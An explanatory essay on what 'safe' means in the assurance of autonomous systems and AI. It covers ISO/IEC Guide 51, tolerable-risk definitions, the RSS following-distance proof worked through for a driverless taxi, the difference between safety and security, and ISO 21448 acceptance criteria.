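# The word "safe" and precise safety terms in the assurance of autonomous systems

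## The word "safe" in assurance, and the advice to avoid it

In engineering, assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that a system has a stated property. For a machine that can injure someone, that property is usually safety. Autonomous systems, which make decisions and carry them out without full, direct human control, have made assurance harder. They have also revived the question of what a person claims by calling a machine "safe". Developers, advertisers, regulators and journalists all use the word, but international standards bodies have advised against some uses of it since 1990.

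Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in one city and writes on its website, "Our vehicle is safe." A reader cannot tell which harms the company means (deaths only, or also whiplash and dented parked cars), or whether the claim covers the cyclist in the next lane as well as the passenger. The statement also gives no conditions, no figure for how often harm may still happen, and no evidence. According to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), the argument in reviews of AI systems generally is no longer just about whether the system is safe, but about which claim is being made, within which system boundary, against which kind of risk and on what evidence.

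### The basic terms, applied to one taxi

The taxi is autonomous, not merely automatic. The *Body of Knowledge definitions* from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy gives a kettle that shuts off when the water boils as an example of an automatic machine. "Autonomous" fits better when the environment is open, there are very many options and the machine must act under considerable uncertainty, for example when classifying an object as a person or a lamp-post. City traffic has all these features, so nobody can list in advance everything the taxi will meet.

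Harm, in the broadest common definition, is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, show how a hazard can lead to harm with the example of a taxi and a pedestrian. As long as the taxi drives in public traffic, a collision with a pedestrian is a latent hazard. It becomes a hazardous event when the taxi does something wrong, such as not slowing down properly, while a pedestrian is nearby. The pedestrian may still jump back, or a second braking system may cut in, so harm follows only if nothing prevents the collision.

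Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. To estimate the probability in the pedestrian example, suppose the taxi fails to slow properly once in 10,000 hours of driving, a pedestrian is in its path 5% of the time, and something averts the collision in half of those cases. If the three are independent, the taxi hits a pedestrian once in 400,000 hours, so a thousand such taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would hit someone about every forty days. Severity depends largely on speed, ranging from a bruise at walking pace to quite possibly a death at 50 km/h.

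The operational design domain, meaning the specific conditions under which the company designed the taxi to work, affects this sum mostly through the 5%. If the company keeps the taxi out of the streets around schools, the figure falls even though the software is the same. The risk therefore depends on both the taxi and its domain, so a safety claim that omits the domain doesn't correspond to a definite risk.

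A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its safety claim. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) explains that engineers use the term "assurance case" when the argument may concern any key property. If the top-level claim is "the taxi is safe" and nobody has settled what that means, a reviewer cannot decide whether a given test result supports it.

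### Guide 51 and its clause on "safe"

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish Guide 51, a rulebook for people who draft safety standards. The current, third edition is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which they confirmed in July 2025. IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplement it for settings where people and machines reduce risk together.

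Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context based on the current values of society. The road-vehicle standards adopted the same idea in different words. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) quotes "freedom from unacceptable risk" from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and "absence of unreasonable risk" from the automotive standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Under any of these definitions, the claim "our vehicle is safe" may be true today even if the taxi kills a pedestrian tomorrow.

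The idea is older than the Guide. William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) treated a thing as safe if its risks are acceptable. Davis (1976), in the *Physics Today* editorial *Public safety*, concluded that scientists and engineers can measure or estimate risk but cannot evaluate safety, because the public or its representatives must decide which risks to accept. The introduction to the first edition of Guide 51, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), likewise treats evaluating risk as an empirical, scientific activity, while judging safety depends on such things as the social and economic background of the society concerned. The taxi company's engineers can supply the figure of one collision in 400,000 hours, but calling the vehicle "safe" adds a judgment that this risk is acceptable, and it is far from obvious that the company is the right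 party to make it.

According to clause 4.1 of the 2014 edition, the general public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when the correct sense is protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". This sense does not fit well with the Guide's own definition of safety, because a hazard that nobody has recognised can carry an intolerable risk, and so can a very severe harm that is unlikely. The gap hardly matters for a helmet, but it matters a good deal for the taxi because, as Nolte and colleagues point out, developers of automated vehicles cannot foresee every scenario at design time.

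Clause 4.2 advises against using "safety" and "safe" as descriptive adjectives when they add no useful information. Readers are also likely to misinterpret the words as an assurance of freedom from risk. The clause recommends naming the objective instead wherever possible, so a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet" and a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant floor-covering".

In 1990 this advice was only a mild note under the definition of safety. It applied where "safety" stood beside or in place of a word for the function, and it said that this usage was "not incorrect" but that the word "need not be used". The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), gave the advice its own clause and strengthened it. Writers should avoid "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives *because* they convey no useful extra information, which implied that they never do. The 2014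 edition changed "because" to "when", so writers must judge case by case.

The recommended phrase in the flooring example also changed, from "non-slip floor-covering" in 1999 to "slip resistant" in 2014. Taken literally, "non-slip" means that nobody will slip, which is the kind of guarantee the clause warns against. "Slip resistant" allows for degrees. The change suggests that a more specific word can overstate safety as much as the word it replaces.

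ISO's committee on consumer policy (2008) proposed the revision that led to the third edition after surveying its members. In the survey, Japan's standards body asked for clearer descriptions of "safety" and "risk management", and eleven countries supported dropping "physical" from the definition of harm. Thailand's standards institute doubted that this would change anything, arguing that injury already means physical harm. The 2014 definition nevertheless omits the word, which at least leaves room to argue that a passenger with lasting anxiety after a near miss has suffered harm.

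ISO/IEC's *Guide to the development and inclusion of aspects of safety* (2019), known as Guide 63, gives similar advice for medical devices in a clause added in that edition. It recommends using "safety" as a noun and not as a descriptive adjective, again with the helmet as an example. Its advice on the adjective is stricter than Guide 51's because it has no "when" condition. A standard may still discuss the safety of an infusion pump, but it should use a better name than "safety pump".

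### From helmets to whole vehicles

Neither guide bans the word. Guide 51 defines "inherently safe design" as measures that remove hazards or reduce risks by changing the design or operation of the product. The Guide ranks these measures first, ahead of guards and protective devices, and ranks information for users last. The adjective is useful there because it distinguishes one kind of measure from the others. Clause 4.2 is aimed at labels such as the one on the helmet. A note to the entry for *safety* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, helps show why that label is a poor one. It warns that the meaning of the word shifts gradually in compounds like "product safety" and completely in "safety belt", and it refers readers to clause 4. People call a belt a safety belt because it protects its wearer, not to report an assessment of the belt's own risks.

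The complaint that the adjective adds nothing does not apply to "Our vehicle is safe" because the company's sentence makes no claim without the word "safe", whereas a "safety helmet" is still a helmet without the word "safety". The other complaint, that readers will hear a promise of no risk, applies fully. But the remedy is harder to apply, because a helmet has roughly one objective and the taxi has a great many. Anyone who cites clause 4.2 against claims that a whole autonomous system is "safe" is extending the clause and needs to justify the extension separately.

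The Guide's drafting rules contain part of that argument. Clause 7.4.1 recommends that drafters express requirements as verifiable performance with values, such as a stopping distance in metres for a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h, and that they minimise subjective terms unless the standard defines them. A claim about the taxi's brakes on a dry road can fail a test if it is written this way, but a claim that the taxi is "safe" can't be tested until someone defines the word.

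The word "unless" in that rule also allows writers to keep "safe" and define it. Marvin Loba and colleagues do this in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025). They hold that a claim that a system is safe must come with a definition of safe operation, and they accept absence of unreasonable risk as the engineers' definition. They still keep the established label in the safety case, partly because an assessor wants to know whether the system is "safe", and they propose adding an argument there to explain how the remaining risk relates to safety.

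*Managing Inherent Risk* gives another reason not to break the company's claim into a long list of stopping distances. In an open context, it argues, engineers cannot foresee and treat every event-level risk separately, so they also need a notion of aggregated risk. A taxi could pass every item on the list and still injure people too often in situations that nobody listed. The top of the safety case therefore still needs some claim about the total risk, whatever words it uses. This means the defensible extension of clause 4.2 is narrower than a ban on the word "safe". A writer should not use a bare "safe" as the claim for a whole system, but should either define it there or replace it with a statement of the overall risk, and in both cases add the specific claims that a test can refute.

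### Whether specialists need the advice

An engineer may object that everyone in the field already knows "safe" never means free of risk, and that spelling it out each time only makes documents longer. The claim about what the field knows is largely right. Nolte and colleagues report that freedom from intolerable risk is a generally accepted notion among engineers. They also note that technical safety standards refer to a probability of harm, which suggests that the people who write them do not expect complex systems to be infallible.

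Passengers, the city that hires the fleet, and the legislators who write the rules for it also read the company's sentence, and they are more likely to take "safe" in its ordinary sense. The Cambridge Dictionary, which Nolte and colleagues cite, defines safety as a state of not being in danger or at risk. Ballantine's Law Dictionary defines "safe" as "out of harm's way" and reserves the more relaxed sense for phrases like "reasonably safe". People can thus agree that automated vehicles must be "safe" while meaning different things by it.

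A taxi that avoided every risk would be so cautious that it lost much of its usefulness as transport, so its developers have to accept some risk in exchange for mobility. Nolte and colleagues warn that if legislators treat safety as absolute when they write rules, those rules will leave developers unsure of their legal position or, at worst, keep the technology off the road.

The evidence about how the public understands "safe" is weaker than the confident tone of clause 4.1 suggests. The clause cites no evidence for the misunderstanding it describes, and dictionaries record usage, not what passengers expect. Nolte and colleagues themselves observe that people accept certain risks when they see enough benefit. It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that the public takes "safe" to mean "no risk". The reply to the engineer holds even if only some buyers or legislators read the word this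 way, because the person who writes the claim cannot know which ones will.

Specialists agree that a safe system still carries some risk, but not on which harms count or whether safety is a matter of degree. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that harm in ISO 26262 covers only injury to persons, while Guide 51 includes damage to property. If the taxi crushes a parked motorcycle and injures no one, it has caused harm under Guide 51 but not under ISO 26262. The York definitions define safety as a degree of freedom from risk, so one taxi can be safer than another, whereas in Guide 51 safety begins once risk falls to a threshold.

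Philip Koopman and William Widen, in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), argue that where a definition leaves such room, companies whose main interest in a standard is compliance have a strong incentive to interpret it in whatever way keeps their costs low. They conclude that a standard's text should state the intended meaning, without relying on outside guidance to stretch its terms. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting under the US National Science Foundation, found no single concise definition of what people mean by "safety" for AI and autonomous systems. The meanings it collected range from a car that never exceeds the speed limit to a system that can explain its own limitations.

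## Finding out which meaning of "safe" is intended

Four of the meanings on the workshop's list cover most safety claims, so someone judging a claim doesn't need the whole list. Four people who work on the driverless taxi might each write "the system is safe" and mean something different. The safety manager means that, on the streets it serves, the taxi injures people no more often than society will tolerate. The engineer who checked the driving software means that the software never lets the taxi follow another car too closely to stop. The supplier of the language model that chats with passengers means that the model won't help anyone build a bomb. The head of cybersecurity means that outsiders cannot take over the steering.

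Any one of these statements can be true while the other three are false. The taxi might keep a perfect distance from other cars but fail to notice cyclists at dusk, and a taxi that nobody can hack may still run a red light. A reader can seldom tell from the wording which meaning the writer intended, but can usually work it out from the evidence given with the claim.

| Meaning | What the writer calls safe | Evidence to expect | What would refute the claim |
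|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk | A whole system in stated conditions | Hazard analysis, injury rates, a safety case | More frequent or more severe harm than the accepted level |
| Mathematical property | A model of the system, or a program | A proof and its assumptions | A run that reaches a forbidden state while every assumption holds |
| Good model behaviour | An AI model | Refusal rates, reports from testers who tried to provoke harmful output | Ordinary or tricky requests that produce harmful output |
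| Security | A system and its data | A list of likely attackers and their methods, results of trial break-ins | A working attack |

In Guide 51 and the road-vehicle standards, "safe" means that the risk is tolerable. The other three meanings are also legitimate. Problems arise when someone presents evidence for one of them as proof of tolerable risk, for instance when an advertisement cites a proof about following distances as proof that the car is safe.

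### A bad state that the system never reaches

In formal verification and control theory, "safe" is a mathematical property. Engineers list the states that must not occur, model how the system behaves, and prove that the model never reaches a listed state. For example, a control engineer might define a region of acceptable positions and speeds and show that the controller keeps the system inside it. Constrained reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error while keeping a penalty under a limit, often uses a weaker version. The limit commonly applies to the average penalty over many runs, so a "safe" program may still enter a bad state occasionally.

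Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is a well-known attempt to define safe driving in this way. It aims for a car that never causes an accident and is careful enough to make up for the reasonable mistakes of others. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) rejects the stronger goal of absolute safety, which requires that no accident can follow an action at any later time. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot stop them from hitting it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying in the parking lot.

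The model turns the legal duty of care into five rules, such as not cutting in recklessly and treating right of way as something that other drivers give. The first rule, not to hit anyone from behind, shows how the mathematics works. In the simplest case two cars drive along a single lane and neither ever reverses. The worst that can happen is that the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may even be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes until it stops. The minimum safe gap is

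$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time, $b_r$ is its guaranteed minimum braking afterwards, and $b_f$ is the assumed maximum braking of the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's. Comparing stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Once their speeds are equal, the gap only shrinks, so it is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped.

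Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerating at up to 3 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels about 15 m before it starts to brake, reaches 31.5 m/s, and takes another 124 m to stop, while the front car stops in about 56 m. The minimum gap is therefore about 83 m. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at only 3 m/s², its braking distance grows to 165 m and the minimum gap to about 125 m.

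In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is below the minimum. The rear car must then keep to the acceleration limit during its response time, brake at the guaranteed rate or harder until the danger ends, and not set off again from a standstill while it is still too close. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. The gap is not dangerous when the car first sets off, and two cars cannot touch without first getting dangerously close. Once the gap falls below the minimum, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is adequate again or the car has stopped, because the formula allows for the worst case. The argument then repeats from the next moment without danger, so it covers the whole journey.

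All of this depends on the assumptions, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge. They write that if the front car brakes harder than $b_f$, the proof no longer holds and there might be an accident. They add that wet roads, ice and snow may require different values. Suppose the taxi keeps a gap of 83 m because its engineers assumed it could brake at 4 m/s², but on a wet evening with worn tyres it brakes at only 3 m/s². In the worst case it hits the car ahead, which has already stopped, at about 57 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to that road. Rain would probably weaken the front car's braking too, but even if both cars lost a quarter of their braking, the minimum gap would be about 106 m, more than the taxi's 83 m.

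The engineers could choose more pessimistic values. If they assume that the car ahead can stop instantly, the last term of the formula vanishes and the gap rises to about 139 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because a car that treated everything in front of it as stationary would disrupt the normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to settle on reasonable values. Choosing the proof's parameters therefore requires a judgment about acceptable risk. Assuming that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² means accepting some crashes when a car brakes at 9 m/s². A reader who sees the phrase "provably safe" should ask which values the proof uses and how often real traffic violates them.

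RSS and tolerable risk also differ in which accidents count. If a lorry swerves into the taxi and kills a passenger, the taxi may have behaved safely in the RSS sense throughout, because it did not cause the crash. An estimate of the risk to passengers would still include the death.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues need more than one kind of safety in their paper. They separate the logic of driving decisions from functional safety, which deals with hardware faults and software bugs, and remark that a vehicle with perfect functional safety can still "crash into everyone and everything" if its driving logic is bad. The RSS proof covers the logic and assumes that the hardware and software run without error. For sensing mistakes, they set a statistical target of one fatality per billion hours of driving. Someone who quotes the paper's "guarantee" therefore has to specify whether it concerns a driving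 rule or a fatality rate.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) rebuilds the driving rule RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining continuous motion with discrete decisions, and proves that cars following the model do not collide lengthwise. It then compiles the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and runs simulations with monitors that measure how well the simulated cars agree with the model. The monitors are arguably more useful for judging a safety claim, because they test whether the cars move as the proof assumes. But the simulation also makes assumptions, so agreement there doesn't establish agreement on a wet road.

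Aviation gives some reason to worry more about choosing the right rule than about proving that a system follows it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The failures lay in requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard. In the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control function MCAS, according to the paper, the hazard of a fault in a single sensor had not been treated properly. A correct proof that the system met an inadequate requirement would not have saved either aircraft. This record may not carry over fully to cars, since aircraft makers verify conventional software slowly and at great expense, and nobody yet knows how to do the same for learned components.

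### Good behaviour of an AI model

A company that calls its large language model safe usually means that the model refuses to explain how to make bombs, avoids hateful text and acts in line with the values its makers chose. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "upstream" safety because it concerns the model itself and not the products that people build with it. Traditional safety engineering is "downstream" because it examines a system where people will use it. The paper's example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers must limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

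Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the AI community uses "safety" as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms. They want to keep the older sense, in which safety belongs to a system together with its environment, because the hazards are in the environment. They point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers but never software on its own. It assesses a program only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane. By that standard, "this language model is safe" is an incomplete claim, as "this software is airworthy" would be.

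Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that some AI researchers have conflated safety with value alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values. In engineering terms, alignment is a system requirement, meaning that it specifies what the system should do to satisfy the people who want it. Safety concerns the harm the system may do to others, even when it does exactly what those people wanted. If developers measure safety by how faithfully a system follows their intentions, they never ask whether those intentions could hurt someone.

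She illustrates the difference with an automated vehicle. A system requirement might be that the vehicle gets into the correct lane for an approaching turn. A matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, decelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². A taxi that forces its way into the turning lane meets the system requirement but violates the safety requirement.

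The distinction is less clear than it looks in the example. The passengers, the company and the driver in the next lane all want the taxi not to barge, so the safety requirement also expresses human wishes, and a developer could write it into a specification of the taxi's values. Khlaaf anticipates part of this reply. She argues that even if developers specify values that rule out harm, complex systems with good specifications still produce dangers that nobody explored, so someone still has to assess the risks. Her argument is most convincing as a point about method. The limit of 2 m/s² came from asking what could go wrong for other people on the road, and asking a model's makers what they want it to do doesn't replace that question. She may not need the further claim that alignment shouldn't count as part of safety.

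*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The word "use" brings context back into the definition, including the other software and hardware, the physical surroundings, the people who work with the system and the social setting. For example, a hospital that relies on a diagnostic program because it is short of doctors uses it differently from one where doctors have time to check each result.

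The definition also makes it harder to decide whether AI caused a harm. A driverless car's software controls the steering and brakes directly, but a diagnostic program influences a doctor who makes the final decision. Habli counts both as ways AI can cause harm. An assessor therefore can't dismiss a bad recommendation just because a human approved it.

### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

If "safe" describes how AI is used, an unreliable AI component may be acceptable inside a safe system. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) develops this idea for machines such as cars and industrial plants. It considers four functions of a modern car: adaptive cruise control, blind-spot warnings, lane assistance and collision avoidance. AI can make the first two smoother and cleverer, and its mistakes in them need not be critical as long as a separate collision-avoidance function, built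 from radar or lidar and simple rules, stops the car in time. An AI mistake that triggers this function is a nuisance, so it becomes a question of the AI's reliability.

They also describe how engineers could add AI to a plant or vehicle that already has a trustworthy controller. A monitor tracks the state of the whole system and selects either the AI or the old controller in each control cycle. If an independent safety function sits underneath, the engineers mainly have to show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with it, and the AI may even keep learning during operation. Without such a function, the engineers must show that the monitor detects trouble before the system becomes unsafe, that the old controller can recover from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can disable the old controller.

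The driverless taxi fits this scheme only partly. Winther and Fredriksen's simple version of lane assistance relies on a cable under the road surface, which few cities have, and no older controller can drive the taxi through a crowded junction. Needless emergency stops are also more than a reliability problem on a fast road, where the car behind may not stop in time. Winther and Fredriksen warn that their examples are simplified, and their general point still holds. If a simple, well-understood device can prevent a particular accident, nobody has to prove that the neural network would have prevented it too.

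*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) takes up the same contrast and ranks systems by how much of the work AI does. Self-driving cars are near the low end. They contain plenty of traditional engineering, so engineers can treat the AI as an untrusted box and check it from outside, although the checker may itself need AI to perceive the road. At the high end are generic language models given instructions and the ability to press buttons on a screen. As the share of AI grows, people tend to stop asking whether they are using it safely and try to make the AI itself safe. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is backwards. They regard aligning opaque models as intractable and want engineers to build diverse, layered protections around them.

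Bloomfield and Rushby's own description of the far end shows why many developers have not followed this advice. When a language model writes software or answers research questions, it is hard to specify a correct result and hard to check for one. The danger also may not come from a failure. A model that accurately answers a question about weapons has worked as well as it could, and there is no obvious counterpart to a radar that brakes before the collision. External checks can still help, for example by filtering answers, but Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the filter will often have to be another AI.

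### What the makers of general-purpose models can claim

A company that builds a general-purpose model cannot know whether a customer will put it into a taxi, a hospital or a homework app. It can't analyse the hazards of settings it doesn't know about, but it still has to decide whether to release the model, and it needs terms for that decision. Some dangers also vary little with the setting. For example, usable instructions for a biological weapon are about as dangerous from a homework app as from the developer's own website.

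McDermid and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind set thresholds for abilities that could raise risk, including helping with biological threats and automating cyberattacks. These abilities resemble what safety engineers call particular risks, which are single events with far-reaching consequences, although they are not hazards in the engineer's sense. The standard example of a particular risk is an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Aircraft designers consider such events separately from ordinary component failures, which sets a precedent for giving a few severe dangers special treatment.

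In traditional engineering, a supplier can assess a part without knowing its final use. ISO 26262 allows the supplier to treat the part as a "safety element out of context" and analyse it for assumed uses. McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that a car maker might fit to every wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to each front wheel with a single motor on the rear axle. Analysing every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than the motor.

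Khlaaf proposes that developers define an operational design domain for AI models, as vehicle engineers do. She argues that without a defined range of operation, the number of possible applications makes the risk intractable to evaluate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly argues that no standard method exists for assessing "general" safety. It warns that AI companies are proposing broad tests of a model's capabilities in place of safety assessments for military uses such as surveillance and target acquisition. It seems that buyers should demand at least a defined domain for such uses. This remedy is less attractive for a general model, because the developer is selling breadth, and Habli notes that developers often deliberately avoid specifying a context.

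It is more workable to keep both kinds of claim and connect them. McDermid and colleagues sketch an overall safety case with separate arguments for the general-purpose model, for any version trained for a specific purpose, and for the complete system. If the taxi company uses a language model to plan routes, the model's developer can report how often its output contains made-up facts or fails to follow instructions under stated test conditions. The company must then work out how a made-up road closure or a route that breaks a height limit would affect the taxi and its passengers. The developer's test results are evidence for the company's safety argument, but they cannot establish on their own that the taxi is safe.

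Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) compare software to the metal in an aircraft component. Aircraft builders expect the metal to be of high quality whatever the component is for, and they likewise expect software to show good development practice. Nobody concludes from the quality of the metal that the airplane is safe. Model developers also have good reason to make claims that hold across many uses, but it is much less obvious that they need the word "safe" for them. "Refuses requests for weapon instructions" or "stays below our threshold for automating cyberattacks" would give the buyer more information.

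### Defences of a broad meaning

Some philosophers think "AI safety" should be defined broadly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. That includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as on catastrophes. They argue against two narrower conceptions, one limited mostly to catastrophic risks from future systems and the other treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

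They object that the engineering conception leaves out work that aims to reduce harm. Proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training do not apply an engineering method, and neither does theoretical work on whether advanced AI would seek resources. This matters to them mainly because the boundaries of a field influence which experts policymakers consult and which research gets priority, so a narrow boundary may leave preventable harms without attention. Their own definition still excludes some work, such as research on whether those who exercise power through AI do so legitimately, or on how AI could help people flourish.

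This is a reasonable way to define a research field, but it doesn't support a company's claim that its product is safe. Research on sprinklers belongs to fire safety whether or not a particular building is likely to burn down. Similarly, a team can do excellent AI safety work on a model that remains dangerous to use. Readers who see "AI safety" in the name of a department or conference should expect a broad range of topics, not a claim about any system.

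*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the meaning of "safety" has widened in AI, without defending or condemning the change. The idea of concept creep comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm gradually come to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones. For example, "bullying" once referred to repeated, intentional aggression among children, and now also covers shunning a colleague at work. Fearnley and Habli use the safety engineer's concern with human health, property and the environment as their baseline. They argue that "safety" in AI has spread to new kinds of harm, especially systemic injustice and threats to human survival, and to milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing.

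The wider meaning of "safe" is clearly useful if it draws attention to injuries that engineers used to overlook. It also makes an unqualified claim of safety harder to support, because few companies could produce evidence for everything readers might take the word to mean. One reader may take "our assistant is safe" to mean that it will not injure anybody, while another may take it to mean that the assistant does not discriminate, does not make lonely users lonelier and will not contribute to the end of civilisation.

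### Safety and security

Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rule of thumb for telling safety from security: safety concerns harm the system may do to its environment, and security concerns harm the environment may do to the system. A taxi running over a pedestrian is a safety problem, while a thief copying passengers' payment details from the taxi is a security problem. Khlaaf makes the same distinction and concludes that engineers studying the harms a model might cause should start from safety methods rather than threat modelling, the usual security method, which is designed to protect a system from its surroundings.

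The rule works well for simple cases but less well for others. A hailstorm that cracks the taxi's sensors harms the system from outside, but few people would treat that as a security problem. If a hacker disables the brakes and the taxi then hits someone, the harm goes in both directions, first to the taxi and then from the taxi to the person.

Other writers distinguish safety from security by intention. Habli treats unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event. (Intention alone isn't enough to classify a harm, because a surgeon's incision is also deliberate physical harm, but the expected benefit may justify it.) *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) likewise defines AI safety in terms of unintended harmful outcomes and confines it to settings without an adversary.

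The two dividing lines give different answers about deliberate misuse, which matters a great deal for AI models. Suppose a terrorist persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. Under the rule of thumb, this is a safety problem because the harm runs from the system into the world, but under Habli's test it is a security event because the user acts maliciously. Bloomfield and Rushby follow their own rule and count harm that rogue users initiate among the safety risks. Neither answer is wrong, but a developer who reports that a model passed its "safety" tests should state whether those tests included people trying to misuse it.

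Engineers translate both "safety" and "security" into Chinese as *anquan*. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, which already refers to the protection of people and premises, for security. English has a separate word for each, so a speaker can signal a change of emphasis by switching words, as the British government did when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

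In Zhao's main example, the developers of an automated vehicle claim in its safety case that they have a protection against every hazardous scenario they identified. An attacker bypasses the digital signature check on software updates and installs a version that changes a threshold in the vehicle's perception. The vehicle may now ignore objects it used to brake for, so the safety claim fails even though the cause is an attack. If the Chinese review documents call the whole matter an *anquan* problem, a reviewer may ask only whether the hazard analysis covered enough scenarios, and not ask for an analysis of possible attackers or evidence that the signature check works.

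The example is invented, and Zhao does not report any review that went wrong in this way. A reviewer working in English could make the same mistake despite having both words available. The mistake is still plausible, particularly where a form or database has a single field for *anquan*, because people tend to fill in the fields they are given. The example also shows why safety and security need separate names even though they affect each other. A security weakness can defeat a safety argument, and Zhao cites guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority that a safety case is incomplete if it ignores security. Reviewers can look for that connection more easily if they have a separate word for each subject.

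Zhao considers established usage the most serious objection. Chinese laws, standards and textbooks already use *anquan* for security, and the Cybersecurity Law will not be renamed to fit a proposed term. Zhao therefore leaves official titles alone and asks authors to add a note at first use, giving the official term and then the new one. Zhao answers the complaint that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term by pointing out that "firewall" and "sandbox" didn't either. The new word may catch on if it saves people explanation, and Zhao expects it to disappear otherwise.

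## Saying how much risk is accepted

When the taxi company's safety manager calls the system safe, the manager means that its risk is tolerable. Anyone checking that claim has to know how much risk the manager accepts and who decided that this amount was acceptable. Engineers' standard phrases describe different things. "Absence of unreasonable risk" refers to a level of risk without giving a number. "As low as reasonably practicable" is mainly about how much effort the company has put into reducing the risk, and "SIL 3" is about how reliable one protective function is.

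### Absence of unreasonable risk

ISO 26262, which deals with faults in the electronics of road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the other definitions this one depends on. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Risk has its usual meaning, harm covers only people, and a hazard counts only if it comes from malfunctioning behaviour.

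ISO 26262 doesn't explain which moral concepts are valid, how much risk they permit, or who decides when people in the same city disagree. In practice, the company that builds the taxi decides first, and a regulator may overrule it later. The company in effect claims that society would accept the remaining risk if it knew about it. That claim is meaningful, but nobody can refute it until someone states how much risk is acceptable, or at least how to determine that amount.

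ISO 21448 keeps the same definition of safety and applies it to dangers that arise without any fault. If a control unit fails and the taxi cannot brake, ISO 26262 covers the problem. If every part works as designed but the cameras cannot pick out a cyclist in dark clothes at dusk, ISO 21448 covers it and calls the cause a "functional insufficiency". The cause may also be a gap in the specification, for example if nobody thought of cyclists riding against the traffic. Citations of ISO 21448 should give the edition. The 2019 wording, which BSI (2023) reproduces in its vocabulary, counts foreseeable misuse as a separate source of risk, while the 2022 edition includes some misuse under functional insufficiencies.

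ISO 21448 also gives developers a way to make the phrase testable. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the developer states an acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. The developer also sets a validation target, a value used to argue that the system meets the criterion. Suppose the taxi company's criterion is that a taxi hits a pedestrian no more than once in 400,000 hours. If collisions occur at random and at a steady rate, a suitable target would be 1.2 million hours of driving without hitting a pedestrian. A fleet that hit people more often than the criterion allows would have less than a 5% chance of meeting that target. Whether one collision in 400,000 hours is acceptable is a separate judgment.

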